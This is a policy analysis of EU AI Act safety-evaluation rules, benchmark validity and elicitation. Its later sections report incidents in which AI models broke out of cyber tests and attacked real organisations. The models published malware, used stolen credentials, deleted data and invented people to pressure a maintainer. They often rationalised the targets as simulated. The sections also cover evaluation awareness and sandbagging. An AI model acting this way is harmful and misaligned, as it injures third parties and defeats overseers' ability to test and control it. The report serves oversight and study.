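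One serious part of the complaint still holds. Suppose Heron's company defines its first dangerous risk tier for biology as a model completing 70% of a set of practical tasks. Its own testers get 55%, while an outside laboratory using a different form of elicitation gets 75%. Both methods are respectable, and the choice between them decides whether the company needs stricter safeguards. The company can add a safety margin, but neither the Act nor the Code establishes who decides which method is state of the art.

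Fixed rules would avoid this dispute but create a worse problem. If the EU had written tests like Anthropic's quick biology tests into law in 2024, providers would still have to run them, although their results are no longer very informative. The Act's fixed compute threshold is already becoming outdated. Because tests lose their usefulness so quickly, an evolving standard is the better choice, provided that someone regularly issues guidance on it.

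### Who supplies the guidance

In October, the European Commission published an analysis of risk responsibilities that gives providers some guidance. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the Code's eighth commitment, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and sets out what a company should do first. But it appeared more than 15 months after the Code, covers only one of the ten commitments, and does not specify which elicitation methods count as state of the art.

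In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter asked the AI Office to publish guidance continuously and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They also warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI, because staff were always working to urgent deadlines. Determining what is state of the art requires following those developments. The Office has since begun this work. Uuk reports that on 16 November it gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

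The AI Office has few people for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The chairs had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the Act. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, which wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If ten providers have models with systemic risk, which is within the range the chairs assumed, the unit has fewer than four people per provider. They have to read the Frameworks and Model Reports, question the companies, test models and prepare enforcement cases before they can write guidance.

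The chairs saw the recruitment process as part of the problem. They contrasted it with that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which has headhunters, pays technical staff far more than governments usually do and hires quickly. The Digital Omnibus now requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but this does not affect the EU's budget procedure, so the law guarantees no particular sum. The Omnibus also adds to the Office's workload, which now includes supervising many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

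The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 to support enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI, can make up for some of this. If the Panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself and appoint Panel members to do the testing. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the Panel's first contribution, which was to supply questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October. The companies had to list every case of a model breaching containment and explain what they had changed since. These questions were part of a later round than the August letters.

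On 23 November, the Panel was still defining the scope of its first work on evaluations, and it has not yet ruled on what counts as state of the art. Eder and colleagues want it to give opinions on disputed methods. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-wrote the memo with an Oxford research group, also recommends that the Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Such a register would settle cases like Heron's 55% and 75%. But it would also give companies a reason to stop at the listed method even when a better one existed, so the Office would need staff to update it often.

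### How California, New York and South Korea differ

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, handles the moving standard differently, by holding companies to standards they write themselves. According to Kodama and Chen, who work at METR, the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have stricter duties and must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their models from theft. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

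A company that can check its conduct against a text it wrote itself has most of the certainty it lacks in Europe, but it can also write a text that promises little. The EU rules require more than companies might choose to promise, but cannot specify exactly how much more.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defends the Californian approach. It argues that rules made too early may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Yet a year after the law passed, the report still treats basic questions as open, including which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort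 incident reports. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Two of the report's authors have since joined organisations with a stake in the result, one at Anthropic and the other at the California office that receives the incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and much faster incident reporting. Illinois has adopted a similar framework. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. The maximum penalty is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000).

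| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Broadly as in California | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree |
| Duty to test | Evaluations before release, at the state of the art | Risk assessment under the company's own framework | As in California, with a more detailed framework | Risk assessment throughout the system's life |
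| Outside review | Required, with exceptions | The framework must describe the use of third parties | Broadly as in California | Not required |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No fixed deadline in the Act |

### One model under four laws

Heron was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the European threshold but below the American and Korean ones. If its company has never trained anything larger, only the EU rules apply. Suppose the company then trains a successor, Heron 2, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $2 billion a year, and releases the model in all four places in March 2028. Heron 2 falls under the EU, Californian and New York rules, and probably the Korean ones.

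The company can run one set of evaluations for all jurisdictions. Tests that meet the European requirements should also support risk assessments elsewhere, since the EU is the strictest about methods and outside testers. Some additions are necessary because the lists of risks differ. The Code's list includes harmful manipulation, which California's does not, while California's includes AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own. A large developer must also send California regular summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The Model Report contains much of the evidence that Korea's ministry would want, but not in the format it would request.

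It is harder to use one Framework in both Europe and California. In Europe, the company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. California requires a public document, and every commitment in it is binding. Posting the full European Framework would expose security details and let California fine the company for breaking any commitment in it, so a careful lawyer would advise a less detailed public version. The company must also keep the European Framework at the state of the art and check with every revision whether the Californian text still describes what the company does.

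The rules differ most on incident reporting. For example, an agent built on Heron 2 might escape its operator's control and disable a machine in a clinic, causing a patient's death. If the danger has passed by the time the company finds out, the company has 72 hours to report to New York, 10 days to report to the AI Office and 15 days to report to California. It could send all three the report it writes for the New York deadline, because the Code lets a company mark information that it does not have yet. It must then send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis no later than 60 days after that.

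Other incidents must be reported under only one of the two sets of rules. If thieves copy Heron 2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the company must tell the AI Office within five days. California requires a report of unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury. If Heron 2 deceives its developer to get around the company's controls, California can require a report even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The Code's deadlines depend on an actual harm or breach. A company that built its reporting system for only one of these laws would miss incidents it had to report under the other.

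Regulators could reduce some of this duplication. Christoph points to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which the EU works with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and others on common evaluation and documentation methods. If they agree, one set of test results could satisfy several regulators. The deadlines, definitions of an incident and publication rules are in legislation, so only legislatures can align them.

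## Whether evaluations measure the risk

Companies report incidents after something has gone wrong, so before a release the AI Office depends mostly on the provider's tests. These tests are useful only if their results support the conclusions people draw from them. The degree to which they do is called validity.

### Three qualities of a good test

The Code requires every evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the safety chapter, defines these terms in its glossary.

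An evaluation has internal validity when its result is as accurate as science allows within the test setting and no flaw in the method could undermine it. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, answers 180 of 200 biology questions correctly, but 120 of the 200 were on a website in its training data. If Heron answered all 120 from memory, it got only 60 of the 80 new questions right, or 75%, so the reported 90% overstates even its ability to answer new quiz questions.

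An evaluation has external validity if its result indicates how the model behaves outside the test. Heron might score 90% on unpublished questions and still be of little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying in the incubator.

Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. An expert who spends a week improvising attacks on Heron and writes up the worst answers may learn a lot, but nobody else can repeat the exercise.

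These qualities can conflict. The easiest way to make a test reproducible is to publish it, and a published test soon ends up in training data. Providers can avoid this by giving the test to the AI Office in confidence, which the Code accepts.

### What general benchmarks cover

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many questions in well-known benchmarks concern the dangers listed in the Code. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, picked five, and added the newer and harder Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

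Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies each tested. The researchers then had three language models label the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers used it to label the full set. A question could have several labels.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, which means stating false things as fact, and 31.2% tested reliability. Not one question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The researchers also grouped the headings under the Code's four compulsory risks. The last column here counts only the questions about the dangerous abilities themselves, such as deceiving people or attacking computers:

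| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | On the dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination or social bias. A wrong answer to an ordinary exam question counted as hallucination. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concern persuasion or deception.

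Few providers would dispute the study's finding that exam-style benchmarks do not test for danger, and the study does not show that providers run no other tests that do. Its survey found biosecurity tests from the non-profit SecureBio in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, but the study did not include them among its six benchmarks. It also used 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies, while the final Code lists 14 and 10. Still, a provider that filled its Model Report with well-known benchmarks would provide almost no information about three of the four compulsory risks, and little useful information about the fourth.

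### How tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them, which can happen within a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for danger, but a provider that had used it in March to define a risk tier would have needed a new test eight months later.

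Tests of dangerous capabilities saturate too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. Once a model outscores nearly all the experts, a further rise in its score is weak evidence of how much more dangerous it has become.

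Contamination is a different fault, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. It affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training, and because many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so a reader could not tell whether a given score was too high or too low. OpenAI had used SWE-bench when testing whether GPT-5 could help improve AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). That ability is part of the loss-of-control risk.

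Testers can keep their questions private, replace them regularly, or plant a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test and remove it from training data. They can also alter the questions. The pipeline in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* alters 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks, covering all four compulsory risks. It rewords each item, makes it more or less formal, reframes it, or asks the model to reconsider its answer. In another version, a second AI model places the request in an invented workplace with instructions, documents and earlier messages. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

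The simple alterations changed the scores of all 18 models by no more than 3.5 points, so memorised wording probably explains only a small part of the results, although a model may recognise a familiar request in new words. The workplace scenarios had a much larger effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 80 to 88. The gap between the two models grew from 8 points to 37, and a company that tested only the bare questions would have missed most of it.

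A human rater compared 96 of the altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only half of the reworded items did. Some of the change in scores may therefore come from a change in what the items test.

The pipeline's worst-case scores, which count only the worst answer to each item, are another 15 to 37 points lower. Part of this drop comes from requiring good behavior on every version of an item. If a model behaves well 90% of the time on each of five versions, and its answers are independent, it behaves well on all five only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. The worst-case score is still the appropriate measure for an attacker who can rephrase a request five times.

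These scores mostly reflect whether a model complies with harmful requests, not how useful its help would be. A small, weak model can therefore be harmless despite a bad score. A powerful model that scores well can become dangerous as soon as somebody removes its safeguards, which is why the Code also calls for testers to have the version with the fewest safeguards.

### Bringing out what a model can do

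A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to elicit it. The same model's scores differed by 30 points between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups. The Code requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could manage and how customers are likely to use the model, for example with the same tools.

Even the number of attempts makes a large difference. Suppose Heron solves a certain hacking challenge one time in ten, and the testers count the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of success over k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k:

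| Attempts allowed | Chance that Heron solves the challenge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 50 | 99% |

All four figures are correct, so a score means little unless the provider states how many attempts it allowed. The right number of attempts depends on the scenario. A hacker can often try fifty times in an evening, while somebody growing a virus may lose a week with each failed attempt.

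Companies differ in how they elicit a model's capabilities during tests, and do not always explain their choices. The Future of Life Institute compared the public documents of eight developers in November 2025. Anthropic reported results over five attempts for a long virology task, OpenAI over 12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind over 10 to 50 for cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also stated that it used extra training, tools and prompting "where relevant", but did not say which it used for which tests, so outsiders could not have reproduced them. The Institute found no mention of elicitation for the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). They may have done some without publishing it, but readers who saw a low score could not tell how hard the developer had tried to elicit a higher one.

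Guidance on elicitation is only starting to appear. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It has standardised how its own teams run elicitation experiments. In July, the international measurement network in which the EU takes part went further and published a step-by-step guide that includes such experiments (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide covers only tests that a computer can grade, so it leaves out studies with human participants.

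### What fifty clean runs prove

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, and small tests cannot rule them out. Suppose Heron's testers ask for help with a nerve agent in 50 independent ways, and Heron refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 50 refusals is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that Heron fails less than about 6% of the time. Statisticians often estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

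Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Even 0.1% may be too high, because if people make a million such requests a year, it allows for 1,000 harmful answers.

Making the trials independent is also hard. A team could write 60 prompts and run each one 50 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. But if Heron's answer depends entirely on the prompt, the team has only 60 independent trials, and the limit is about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, but attackers search for a prompt that works and then share it.

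The open pipeline's 1,188 items would give about 300 for each of the four risks if spread evenly. If a model handled all 300 safely, that would show its failure rate is below about 1%, but only for requests like those in the benchmarks.

### From the screen to the laboratory

The gap between test scores and real harm is easiest to see in biology, where researchers have run human uplift studies. Two of these studies, published in February 2026, used models of the same generation, from around mid-2025, and got very different results.

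Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on computer tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to long programming problems. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

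The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. The novices were poor at drawing out the models' abilities, so a test of the model alone would have overestimated what these novices could do with it. More skilled users might close that gap.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Without a teacher or written protocol, the participants attempted tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

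Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to rule out an effect of AI. With nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about three quarters in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The partial results favoured AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. A model that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold,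 with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so they might help novices more. Many people instead explain results like these by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from hands-on work, which would mean that better models would not help novices much. But *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

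The reanalysis shows that a provider cannot use the 2025 trial to argue that a 2026 model is safe. It compared advice without repeating the laboratory work, so it does not prove that 2026 models would help more novices finish that work. Although the trial was carefully run, with the analysis plan registered before the researchers knew which group was which, it lost much of its relevance to new models within months of publication.

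*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should abandon statistical tests and instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. One of its reasons is that regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. Under the Code they nearly do, because a company may not proceed if a risk is unacceptable. The Code also lists statistical significance and power among the ways to show internal validity. Still, the argument has some merit, because the success rates did not settle what effect AI had, while the conversations showed why the novices got stuck and which of those obstacles newer models might remove.

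### Evidence for the other risks

The two biology studies don't cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the Code puts in the same category as biological weapons, so a company that relied on them for the whole category would be guessing about most of it.

Cyber offence is easier to test realistically, because a tester can build a working computer network with real flaws and let the model attack it. Providers also use capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The Future of Life Institute found more detail about elicitation for cyber tests than for most others. A practice network usually lacks defenders who notice an attack and respond, so success there may overstate the danger. A failed test can understate the danger if the model had too few attempts or poor tools. The unplanned break-ins of summer 2026 settled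 part of the question by showing that models could get into real organisations' systems.

Harmful manipulation has weaker evidence. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, seven of nine providers got their lowest score on this risk, but the measurement was also least reliable here. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two AI graders' agreement with human raters on manipulation was 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 among the human raters. For all risks together, the graders came close to the human level. Hong and colleagues point out that randomised trials have already measured AI's effect on political persuasion, so better methods exist. Such a trial can show that a conversation changes someone's opinion, but not what happens when thousands of accounts try to persuade a population that also hears from friends, newspapers and the other side.

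The evidence is thinnest for loss of control. Of the 844 questions that Prandi and colleagues counted towards it, 813 were about misalignment with human intent, and most of these tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can know these theories and still ignore an order to stop. In the open pipeline, human raters checked only five answers on loss of control, compared with 50 on manipulation.

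Providers do have more direct tests for loss of control. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its model 50 attempts at tasks meant to reveal whether it could deceive its overseers. But these tests have no equivalent of the control group in an uplift study, which compares people who have AI with people who don't. Testers have to stage a situation and infer how the model would behave in a real one, and the inference fails if the model recognises the staging. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, notes that some of the abilities behind this risk are starting to appear in current models. It also points to the Code's requirement that testers minimise sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

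### Is the science too immature to regulate?

These weaknesses could support an argument that legislators should have waited for the science to improve before requiring tests. If no test can establish how dangerous a model is, a legal duty to test produces paperwork and false reassurance.

A test can rule out a danger without measuring it. If Heron cannot explain why a routine cell culture has died, even with good tools, many attempts and its safeguards removed, it is very unlikely to guide a novice through the much harder job of producing a virus. The company can then conclude that Heron adds little to the probability of an attack without knowing that probability exactly. On the same reasoning, the Code allows a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out a risk.

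A low benchmark score is evidence of low risk only if the test is easier than the real task and covers something the attacker needs and cannot get elsewhere. The testers must also try at least as hard as an attacker would to elicit the capability, and the model must not be holding back. Weak elicitation is the most common reason this inference fails. Five developers' documents do not mention elicitation, and that omission is therefore more worrying than a low score is reassuring.

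More importantly, the reply works only for models that fail the easy tests. Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick biology tests. The tests can no longer rule out danger in such models, and no other method yet measures it reliably. Immature science is a real obstacle that a company cannot remove by spending more on the same tests.

The difficulty of measuring a risk does not mean the law should drop the duty to assess it. When a provider cannot rule out a danger, it is sensible to assume the danger exists and strengthen the safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Some safeguards are also easier to test than the danger itself. A company can send 3,000 varied requests to a filter and count how many get through, whereas nobody can run 3,000 attempts to build a weapon. The company still has to allow for attackers who will keep looking for other requests that get through.

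Immature science accounts for only some of the weaknesses described here. Statisticians have known for decades how to bound the rate of a rare failure and how to calculate the number of participants a trial needs. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) drew its advice on benchmarks and uplift studies from established practice in fields such as statistics, psychology, economics and biology. A provider that reports a score without the number of attempts, or treats 50 refusals as proof of safety, is ignoring existing methods, and the AI Office can ask it to use them without waiting for new research.

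## Models that recognise tests, and tests that cause harm

Statistics can show that a model's failure rate is below a given limit only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, puts that assumption in doubt, as does sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

Recognising a test and deliberately underperforming can each occur without the other. Heron, the imaginary model, might write "this looks like a benchmark" in its reasoning and still answer as well as it can. It might also deliberately do poor work on a customer's real project.

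Sandbagging and test awareness undermine different conclusions. If Heron sandbags on a set of biology tasks, its low score no longer rules out a danger. Awareness alone leaves ability scores more or less intact, but it undermines conclusions about what a model tends to do. If Heron obeys an order to stop in 500 tests and recognises all of them as tests, the company has learned how Heron behaves when it suspects a test, but very little about how it would respond to the same order from a customer.

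A model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, which is the usual worry, but it may also behave worse. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations while writing that the targets were simulated or part of an exercise. A provider that detects this belief during a test may therefore not know whether its results look too good or too bad.

### Tests that reached real systems

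On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In response, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

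All four cases began in capture-the-flag challenges built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it described the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
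| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. In one it downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real | A replica of the whole internet, until it changed its conclusion |
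| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's details | Part of the exercise |

According to Fortune (2026), the research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one, and none of the organisations in the first three cases had noticed the intrusion on its own. The Opus 4.6 case is odd because the model tried eight times to give up. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the challenge impossible to solve, but the command for ending the task did not work.

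The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

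According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates come from one difficult challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the rules. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

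Meta and Google also confirmed breaches by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, both from 2026.

The next disclosure, on 9 October, was milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site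 Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

By then several testers had paused their work. Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and could not resume most evaluation work until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, explains that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

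These pauses are themselves an obstacle for a provider with a release date. A company that needed an outside cyber test of a new model in August 2026 might have found nobody able to run it safely.

### What the models recognised

In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, and now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. The experiments behind this change are among the most detailed measurements of what a model recognises about its surroundings, and they also show how much the results depend on the method.

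The simplest method is to read the model's chain of thought, the working text that it writes between actions, and count its statements about whether its surroundings are real. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model described what it saw as simulated in 72% of cases and did not address the question in 27%. It clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of cases. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that were not partway through an attack. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so how often the model recognised real evidence depended on whether it had already begun an attack.

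Testers can also interrupt a run to question the model. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility around the time it committed to its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the malicious software. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when promised that its answer would stay private (27% of answers) than when asked an ordinary question (13%). A rate of evaluation awareness therefore means little unless the tester states when and how they asked the question.

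Neither method establishes whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, so Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited point. Adding clearer evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It continued the attack in about 45% of reruns with or without the clearer evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those reruns.

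Opus 4.7 responded more to notices and instructions than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when the testers added proof that the company existed. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A test that measured only whether Opus 4.7 could tell real from simulated would not have shown whether it checked that it had permission, which was what mattered.

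These are small experiments on a few transcripts, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. It trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. It also tried to read the models' internal activity, which could help detect suspicions a model never writes down. But the tools for this can produce made-up explanations, and they gave only weak evidence.

AISI ran its own investigation and found much the same thing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

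Evidence on sandbagging is scarcer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* is a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the document in which a provider describes its tests of a model). It reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one completion in 500,000 (0.0002%) and found no sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring, but a monitor works from what the model wrote and can't easily distinguish a deliberately poor answer from the best the model could do.

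### Better behaviour, or better recognition

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

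Anthropic has some good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks where the model is rewarded for stopping. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions started from the same point, so the difference in training probably explains the difference in scores.

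But the scores come from simulations, where a model might also score better because it had learned to recognise tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. This is equally consistent with a model that would behave well in reality and one that would mistake a real setting for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting how often the models write that they suspect a test, since a model may also suspect one without saying so.

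Anthropic's ordinary tests had given little warning. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises of this kind and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. A provider could make the same choice in good faith, because when a test finds no difference between two models, the result alone doesn't show whether the test could have detected one.

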